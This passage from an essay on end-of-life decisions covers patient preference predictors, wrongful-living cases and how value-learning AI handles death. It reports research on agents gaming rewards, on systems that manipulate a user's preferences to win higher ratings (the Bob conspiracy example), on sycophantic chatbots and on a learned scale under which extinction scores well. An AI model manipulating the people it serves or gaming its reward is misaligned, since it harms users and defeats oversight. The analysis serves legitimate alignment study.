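Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that the proposal faces a dilemma. If a patient's messages reveal her wishes, relatives would do better to read them, because fine-tuning strips out whether she was joking, whom she was writing to and how long ago. If the messages don't reveal her wishes, the model will still produce an answer in her style, based on what other people tend to want. Marchegiani would use AI only to find relevant statements and show them word for word with their dates. That seems safer when a patient has said something clear. When there are only many weak hints, someone still has to interpret them, and a tested model might do that better than an exhausted relative.

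Consent is another problem, because few people write emails expecting them to be used in deciding whether they live. Earp and colleagues would ideally get the patient's permission in advance, and otherwise ask her surrogate or use only public material. They would also honour any request to leave out certain data. But a surrogate who chooses the data may influence the prediction, and the 26-year-old woman's husband and parents could disagree about which data to use, too.

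Critics also worry that relatives who disagree with a predictor may feel they have to prove it wrong. Earp and colleagues want use of the predictor to be optional and people to remain responsible for the decision. Current chatbots may cause the opposite problem by deferring to relatives. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (2026) tested AI advisers in simulated conversations with patients' caregivers and found that the advisers often gave advice without asking what the patient wanted.

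Even a perfect predictor would not settle how to treat Margo. Earp and colleagues aim to identify the preferences patients held when they were last autonomous, so a P4 would report that Margo refused antibiotics, which her doctors already know. They add that her present attitudes may deserve consideration in their own right. They would also correct for irrational fears, so that a phobia of needles wouldn't prevent a patient from getting treatment that fits her values. The P4 would then predict something closer to what a better-informed version of the patient would advise than to what she would actually choose, and no record of that advice exists to test the prediction against.

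### When doctors keep a patient alive against her wishes

Clear instructions do not always help. Lynch and colleagues report that 618 patients in the SUPPORT study said they had written directives, but only 36% of their medical records mentioned the subject and only two contained the directive itself. Funer and Hempeler (2026) argue that enthusiasm for predicting patients' wishes shouldn't distract from using digital tools to help people record them. Digital records would at least be easier to find, though a doctor could still ignore them.

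A patient whom doctors revive against her instructions may sue for *wrongful living*, claiming that her continued life is a harm. (In a *wrongful life* claim, by contrast, a disabled child argues that she should never have been born.) Lynch and colleagues found that courts had routinely refused to award adequate damages, reasoning that continued life is not a harm the law can compensate.

The leading case is *Anderson v. St. Francis–St. George Hospital* (Ohio Supreme Court, 1996). Edward Winter, aged 82, had asked his doctor not to revive him. When his heart went into a dangerous rhythm, a nurse restored a normal rhythm with an electric shock. Two days later he had a stroke that left him partly paralysed, and he lived for almost two more years. The court refused to treat those years as an injury. It accepted that unwanted treatment can be battery (unlawful touching). But the shock itself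 had done him no physical damage, so his estate could recover at most a token sum.

Damages normally put a person in the position she would have been in without the wrong. Winter would have been dead, so the court would have had to compare his last two years with death. Courts can probably make such a comparison at least sometimes, since judges who let surrogates stop treatment in a patient's best interests have already accepted that living longer can be worse for her. On the deprivation account, a court could measure the loss by asking whether the extra years were bad enough to lower the total value of the patient's life.

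That measure would give nothing to a patient who came to enjoy the extra years, even though her doctors also ignored her refusal. Dax Cowart was happy to be alive and still thought that his doctors had wronged him. Lynch and colleagues therefore propose that doctors be liable for a form of battery if they recklessly or intentionally disregard a directive. The wrong would then be overriding the patient's decision, so a court could find the doctors liable without deciding that she was better off dead, though it would still have to set the damages. In 2019 a Montana jury awarded about $400,000 to the estate of Rodney Knoepfle, whom hospital staff had revived despite his instructions, for his medical bills and his suffering afterwards.

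## What AI systems that learn human values do and should do with these cases

An AI system that learns human values usually ranks its options by giving each one a number, so it can't decline to compare a patient's life with her death the way a court can. If its designers don't choose a number for death, the learning method will set one by default.

### The zero at the end of an episode

Many of these systems use *reinforcement learning*, in which a program (the agent) takes actions, receives a number (the reward) after each one, and learns to maximize the total. Training usually runs in episodes, such as single games or conversations. The agent receives no rewards after an episode ends, so whatever would have come next adds zero to the total.

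Suppose such a system manages the dialysis patient's treatment and her death ends the episode. If the system has learned a reward of 3 for each of the five years she could live, continuing treatment totals 15 and stopping totals 0, so it continues. If it has learned a reward of −2 for each year, continuing totals −10, so it stops.

The deprivation account gave the same results, so a default of zero isn't necessarily a mistake, provided that the reward scale has its zero in the right place. But many systems learn from people's comparisons between options, which can leave the position of zero open. A standard model assumes that the chance of someone choosing A over B depends only on the gap between their scores:

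ln(P(A) / P(B)) = score(A) − score(B)

Subtracting 4 from every score doesn't change the gaps between scores, so the predicted choices stay the same. But it would make stopping look better than continuing, as the same shift did on the deprivation account. Comparisons that include death could set the zero point, but in health surveys the zero point shifted with the wording of the question.

The system's choice also depends on how far ahead it plans. If the patient's first year would be worth −4 while she adjusts, and the next four would be worth 3 each, dialysis is worth 8 in total. A system that plans only one year ahead would compare −4 with 0 and stop the treatment.

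Programmers met this problem in imitation learning, where an agent learns a task from an expert's demonstrations. *DERAIL* (2020), which describes a set of tests for such methods, credits Kostrikov and colleagues with showing in 2018 that many implementations wrongly give the end of an episode a value of zero. In one test, an agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or go to a third state that ends the episode early. The agent should stay if it earns a point at every step and leave if it loses one. An algorithm that gives only negative rewards will do badly when the agent should stay but well when it should leave, so a faulty algorithm can look competent if the test suits its bias.

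*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) distinguishes *survival bias*, where an agent keeps going to collect positive rewards, from *termination bias*, where it stops early to escape negative ones. One method trains a second program to estimate the probability that an action came from the expert, and can use the logarithm of that probability as the reward. Logarithms of numbers below 1 are negative, so the agent loses points by continuing, however well it copies the expert. Even an action rated 90% likely to be the expert's earns about −0.1.

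One repair is to learn a reward for the time after the episode ends. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) gives a formula for the value of the last step, where *r* is a reward and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

value = r(last step) + γ r(ended) + γ² r(ended) + γ³ r(ended) + …

If γ is 0.9, the weights on r(ended) add up to 9, so with a learned reward of −0.5, ending subtracts 4.5 points from the total. The algorithm learns this reward from the expert's demonstrations and the agent's own attempts.

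These papers are about agents learning tasks, so applying them to patients is an inference. A learned value for death would be better than an arbitrary zero, but it would depend on whose records supplied the demonstrations. Most hospice stays end in death, so an algorithm that copied hospice staff might treat death as the goal. *Addressing reward bias* also warns of problems when an episode can end in several ways. Dialysis can end because the patient dies or because she gets a new kidney, and a system that gave both endings the same value would be useless.

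### Agents that can die themselves

Theorists found the same default when they studied the death of the agent itself. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) analyses AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that could learn any environment a computer can simulate. The probabilities AIXI assigns to its next observation can add up to less than 1. If they add up to 0.97, Martin and colleagues interpret the missing 0.03 as the chance that the agent dies and observes nothing more. They prove that, for a reward-maximising agent, this is equivalent to a 3% chance of entering a permanent state with zero reward.

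The range of the rewards then determines the behavior of an agent that knows its environment. If rewards run from 0 to 1, the agent avoids any action that would certainly kill it. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever it can. Martin and colleagues suggest using this as a safeguard, by designing an AI to destroy itself once it becomes dangerously capable, though they admit that a suicidal agent would itself be a risk. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) revisits the death interpretation while extending AIXI to a wider range of goals.

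Martin and colleagues also prove that AIXI becomes more confident that its environment is safe each time it survives a risk, because it can never observe its own death. Suppose an agent starts out thinking it equally likely that its environment is safe or that it has a 10% chance of dying at every step. It will put the probability of the dangerous environment at 26% after surviving ten steps and at 11% after twenty, even if the environment really is dangerous.

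A value learner is usually still running after the patient dies and can record her death, so it can avoid this mistake when judging whether a treatment is safe. It could still make a similar mistake when judging whether the treatment is good for patients, if it learns that only from patients who are alive to rate it.

### Feedback from the people who remain

Chatbot developers commonly use *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People rate or compare the chatbot's responses, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and the chatbot trains to score highly with that model. Suppose that a medical system learned in this way from patients' ratings of their lives, on a scale from −5 to 5. It tries a cautious policy on 100 patients, all of whom survive, and a reckless policy on another 100, half of whom die:

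| | Cautious policy | Reckless policy |
|---|---|---|
| **If survivors rate their lives at 2 and 3** | | |
| Average rating | 2 | 3 |
| Total of all ratings | 200 | 150 |
| **If all survivors rate their lives at −2** | | |
| Average rating | −2 | −2 |
| Total of all ratings | −200 | −100 |

The average leaves out the deaths, so the reckless policy looks better in the first case. The total treats each missing rating as zero, which favours the cautious policy when life is going well and the reckless one when it isn't. Reporting the number of deaths alongside the ratings would make the problem visible, but someone would still have to decide how many points to subtract for each death.

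### Systems that change the people who judge them

A system can also get better ratings by changing the people who give them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model this possibility in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. At each step, the person is in a *cognitive state*, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each state has its own standard for rating the system's actions, and those actions can move her from one state to another.

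Their main example is Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. He gives the system 10 points for each step it leaves him alone and −100 if it shows him a conspiracy theory. But seeing one turns him into a believer, who gives 100 points for each one after that. Over two steps, showing him conspiracy theories scores −100 + 100 = 0, and leaving him alone scores 20. Over three steps, the scores are 100 and 30. A system that adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them will therefore convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

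Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of what it would mean for a system to serve someone whose preferences can change:

| Notion | Whose ratings count | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as she is at each step | Rewards making her easier to please |
| Final reward | The person as she is at the end | Ignores all her earlier objections |
| Initial reward | The person as she is at the start | Can lock in her first preferences |
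| Natural shifts | The person she would have become without the system | Gives up on helping her improve on that course |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, but the system may not alter how her preferences develop | Often leaves the system nothing to do |
| Myopic reward | The person now, judging one step only | Still rewards quick tricks such as clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One chosen version of her | Somebody has to choose the version |
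| ParetoUD | Every version she could become, each of which must find the result at least as good as if the system did nothing | Often permits only doing nothing |

"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" compares eight notions of alignment for people whose preferences can change. It argues that ordinary RLHF resembles one of them, final reward, and that coherent extrapolated volition is a form of another, privileged reward. It concludes that all eight either permit unwanted influence or are too cautious to be practical.

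No formula that uses only the ratings could avoid this. Carroll and colleagues describe Diana, who is slumped on the sofa and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her into exercising. Once she has exercised, she wants it to nudge her even when she is tired. The ratings in her case are the same as in Bob's, but nudging Diana seems much more defensible than converting Bob. Likewise, a value learner could not determine from ratings alone whether the campaigner's transformation into a contented gardener was more like Bob's or Diana's.

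Carroll and colleagues also disagree with Bykvist about a case in which a person's preferences don't reverse. Before the system influences him, he rates inaction at 5 and influence at 0. Afterwards he rates them at 25 and 20. He always prefers inaction, but real-time reward favours influencing him, because an influenced step scores 20 and an uninfluenced one scores 5. Carroll and colleagues count this against real-time reward, since it overrides a preference he holds in both states. Bykvist's attitude grid for lives A and B has the same structure, but he concludes that the life rated higher from inside is better for the person. Both may be right, if Bykvist is describing what is good for someone and Carroll and colleagues are describing what a machine may do to him.

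Their model does not represent someone who has died. It assigns the person a cognitive state at every step up to a fixed end point, and in their examples people change but never cease to exist. One could add an empty state, but someone would have to choose a reward for it.

The implications of the eight notions here are inferred from their definitions. Initial reward would use the dialysis patient's rating of −8 for her own death. Under final reward, there would be nobody to consult. Natural shifts would work well if the system caused her death, since the judges would be the later selves she would have had without it, but no later selves would be left to judge if she would have died anyway. ParetoUD would depend on what counts as doing nothing. If her dialysis continues automatically, a single possible future self who was glad to be alive could stop the system from granting her request to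 end it. If the machine stays off until the system acts, a single possible self who wanted to die could block treatment.

### Training with hindsight

People often rate advice before they know how it turned out, which rewards a chatbot for raising false hopes. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tried showing evaluators a simulated outcome before they rated the advice. Their chatbots advised on shopping, restaurants and courses. In training, a larger language model played the customer, simulated what happened after each decision, and then rated the advice. If a separate simulation determines the outcome that the customer sees before rating, the chatbot gains nothing by distorting the customer's expectations.

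They then tested two shopping chatbots on 200 people. Each participant had a requirement, such as 8K resolution in a television, and had to ask the chatbot which products met it. *True utility* was −1 if they bought something unsuitable, 0 if they bought nothing, and up to 1 if they bought something suitable at a good price. Buyers could return the product after learning whether it met their requirement, and returns were the measure of regret.

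| | Ordinary RLHF | Hindsight training |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Customers were about equally satisfied at first, but those who used the ordinary chatbot did worse on average than if they had bought nothing. The chatbots were small and much weaker than current ones, so the size of the effect may be different today, but the reason for it should still apply.

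Everyone in these tasks was still there to judge the outcome, and most shopping mistakes are reversible. If a simulated patient dies, she has no hindsight to report. A language model asked to play her would probably produce a rating anyway, but no patient who had died could give one. A living person could instead be told that the advice leads to death and rate it before anything happens. That rating would be useful, but it would be an informed preference held in advance, not hindsight.

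Training a system to reduce regret could be dangerous if some of the people it advises might die. Suppose that 100 patients follow one system's advice, all survive, and 23 regret it. Another 100 follow a second system's advice, 50 die, and 10 of the survivors regret it. The second system's regret rate is lower than the first's 23%, whether we divide by the 50 survivors (20%) or by all 100 patients (10%).

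### How steady people's answers are

One problem with judgments made in advance is that people don't always give the same answer twice. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in eight ways, including their number of dependent children, the years of life they stood to gain, and their past violent crimes. Each session had 60 pairs, six of which recurred within and across sessions over up to two weeks.

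The 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions changed their response to a repeated pair about 6–20% of the time, and more often when the choice was hard. Simple AI models, each trained on one person's answers, also made many more errors when predicting the answers of the least consistent people than those of the most consistent. For one type of model, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher.

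Some changes might reflect tiredness and others a change of mind after reflection, and Keswani and colleagues point out that a record of choices alone often can't show which. Their participants were laypeople deciding about imaginary strangers. Patients' choices about their own lives may be more stable, or less stable if they are in pain.

Asking more than once would help a system avoid acting on a passing answer. Suppose a patient has a 10% chance on any given day of giving an answer that departs from her settled view. A system that acts on one request to die would be wrong about 10% of patients who really want to live. Requiring requests on three separate days would reduce that to 0.1%, but it would also delay 27% of patients who really want to die, because they would give at least one contrary answer. These figures assume each day's answer is independent. A depression that lasts months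 could produce the same mistaken answer every time, so the three requests would have to be far apart or come with some check on the patient's mood.

### Six rules compared

Designers could choose among at least six rules for outcomes that remove or replace the person whose values a system has learned:

1. **Latest judgment.** Rate each outcome by the last judgment the person gives of her life in it.
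2. **No judge, no outcome.** Leave out any outcome in which nobody remains to judge it, and otherwise ask the person living in the outcome.
3. **Prior preference.** Use what she wants before the choice.
4. **Informed prior preference.** Use what she would want before the choice if she knew the relevant facts.
5. **A caring chooser.** Ask what someone who cares about her would choose for her.
6. **No removal without a request.** Never irreversibly end or replace her unless she has asked for it.

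Four cases show how they differ. In the first, the dialysis patient wants to live, and the system could end her treatment while she sleeps. In the second, a well-informed patient has asked repeatedly to stop dialysis. If she stopped, she would rate her life at 5 in her last weeks, but if doctors forced her to continue, she would eventually rate it at 6. In the third, a mother enjoys life on dialysis but wants to stop so that her daughter, who looks after her, can train as a nurse. She would be more at peace with that decision (5) than with living on (3). In the fourth, the system could give the campaigner the drug that turns her into a contented gardener. The gardener would rate her new life at 9, while the campaigner would rate her life without the drug at 7.

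The verdicts below are inferences from the rules and these invented numbers, not experimental results:

| Rule | Unwanted death | Competent refusal | Sacrifice for a child | Contented successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Latest judgment | No objection if she never knows | Forces treatment | Allows it | Gives the drug |
| 2. No judge, no outcome | Prevents it | Forces treatment | Forces treatment | Gives the drug |
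| 3. Prior preference | Prevents it | Respects it | Allows it | Withholds the drug |
| 4. Informed prior preference | Prevents it | Respects it | Allows it if her daughter has no other way to train | Withholds the drug, unless the facts change her mind |
| 5. A caring chooser | Prevents it | Could go either way | Probably forces treatment | Could go either way |
| 6. No removal without a request | Prevents it | Respects it | Allows it | Withholds the drug |

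Under the latest-judgment rule, a sudden death can score as well as survival if the patient was content when last asked, the evening before. The second rule prevents that death but ignores the risk of death, as the regret test did by leaving deaths out.

A caring chooser can judge even outcomes that contain no evaluator, as the guardian angel did for people who might never exist. But people who care about a patient disagree about whether to put her welfare or her wishes first. Dax Cowart's mother, for example, consented to the treatment he refused. Someone who cared only about the nurse's mother would not let her make the sacrifice, since she would lose good years.

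The third, fourth and sixth rules all respect competent patients' right to refuse treatment, and under all three the system withholds the drug. The rules give different results when the patient is mistaken. Suppose she wants to stop dialysis only because she wrongly expects it to become painful. Following either her prior preference or her request would lead to her death. Following her informed preference wouldn't, but a system can't observe that preference and might infer it from too idealised a version of her. The safest way to use the fourth rule is to tell her the facts and ask again, so that the system can rely on her answer instead of a prediction.

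Waiting for that answer usually does less harm than a wrongful death. Suppose that a patient who really wants to live would lose 15 points by dying, and that a month's delay would reveal any mistake. If a patient who really wants to die loses 2 points for each year she lives, the delay leaves her about 0.17 points worse off, and it is worthwhile if there is more than about a 1% chance that the request is a mistake. If she is in agony and loses 60 points a year, the delay leaves her 5 points worse off, and the chance of a mistake would have to exceed 25%. A fixed waiting period would be too long for a patient in such agony and perhaps too short for someone else.

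The sixth rule is incomplete because it gives no guidance about patients who can't make a request. Following it strictly would keep a permanently confused patient alive in constant pain. For these patients, a system could follow the order that hospitals already use, from advance directives to best interests, possibly with help from a patient preference predictor. A person who can hear objections should make the final decision.

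The rule also can't settle how to allocate scarce treatment. If two patients need the only available kidney, one of them may die without having asked to, whatever the system does.

It is also hard to say which changes replace a person. Diana's exercise habit surely doesn't, and the campaigner's drug does, but a long series of small nudges could have the same effect as the drug. An antidote wouldn't make the drug harmless, because the gardener wouldn't want to take it. A change should therefore count as reversible only if the system must undo it when the earlier self's instructions require that, even if the later self is content. This rule would give the campaigner power over the gardener, which would be reasonable for a trial period but hard to justify after thirty years.

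### When nobody is left to consult

If a system wrongly lets one patient die, her daughter or her doctors can complain and its designers can correct it, but nobody could report the mistake if an outcome killed everyone. The consequences of each rule for extinction are again inferences, though the default zero works the same way as it does for one patient. If eight billion people each had a learned reward of −0.1 a year, another year of human life would score −800 million and extinction would score zero. A small error in the scale's zero point could therefore make extinction score far higher than survival.

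An AI system that ignored outcomes with no one left to judge them would rule out actions certain to cause extinction, but it would overlook the risk of extinction in other actions. It would treat a project with a 50% chance of killing everyone and a 50% chance of making people slightly happier as a pure gain. Using the last answers people gave would be no better if they died without warning. Relying on a caring chooser would mean either imagining one or using the AI system itself, whose understanding of care is what its designers were trying to get right.

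People's preferences before the choice still provide an answer, because people alive now can have views about a future without them. Most presumably want humanity to continue, some because of their children or projects that will outlast them. But a system that counts preferences has to combine those views with the views of anyone who wants humanity to end. The sixth rule avoids this, since one person's request to die doesn't permit a system to kill anyone else. The rule would never permit killing everyone, because infants can't make requests.

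None of this evidence directly represents people who would never be born as a result. They have no preferences to collect, so their interests are considered only if people alive now care about them or designers add a separate view about the value of new lives.

A population of contented successors would be harder to detect than extinction, because the successors would give plenty of feedback, all of it favourable. A value learner that had gradually made everyone easier to please would appear successful by its own measurements. To find the problem, its designers would have to record what people wanted before the system began to influence them and compare that with later preferences.

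AI systems couldn't simply enforce a record of today's human values forever. Almost everyone alive today will be dead in a hundred years, and their descendants will have different values whether or not AI influences them. Carroll and colleagues suggest that their model could cover the changing preferences of a whole society. Natural shifts would be a useful comparison in such a model because they are the changes that would have happened without the system. But once AI is part of everyone's upbringing, there may be no good evidence of what those changes would have been.
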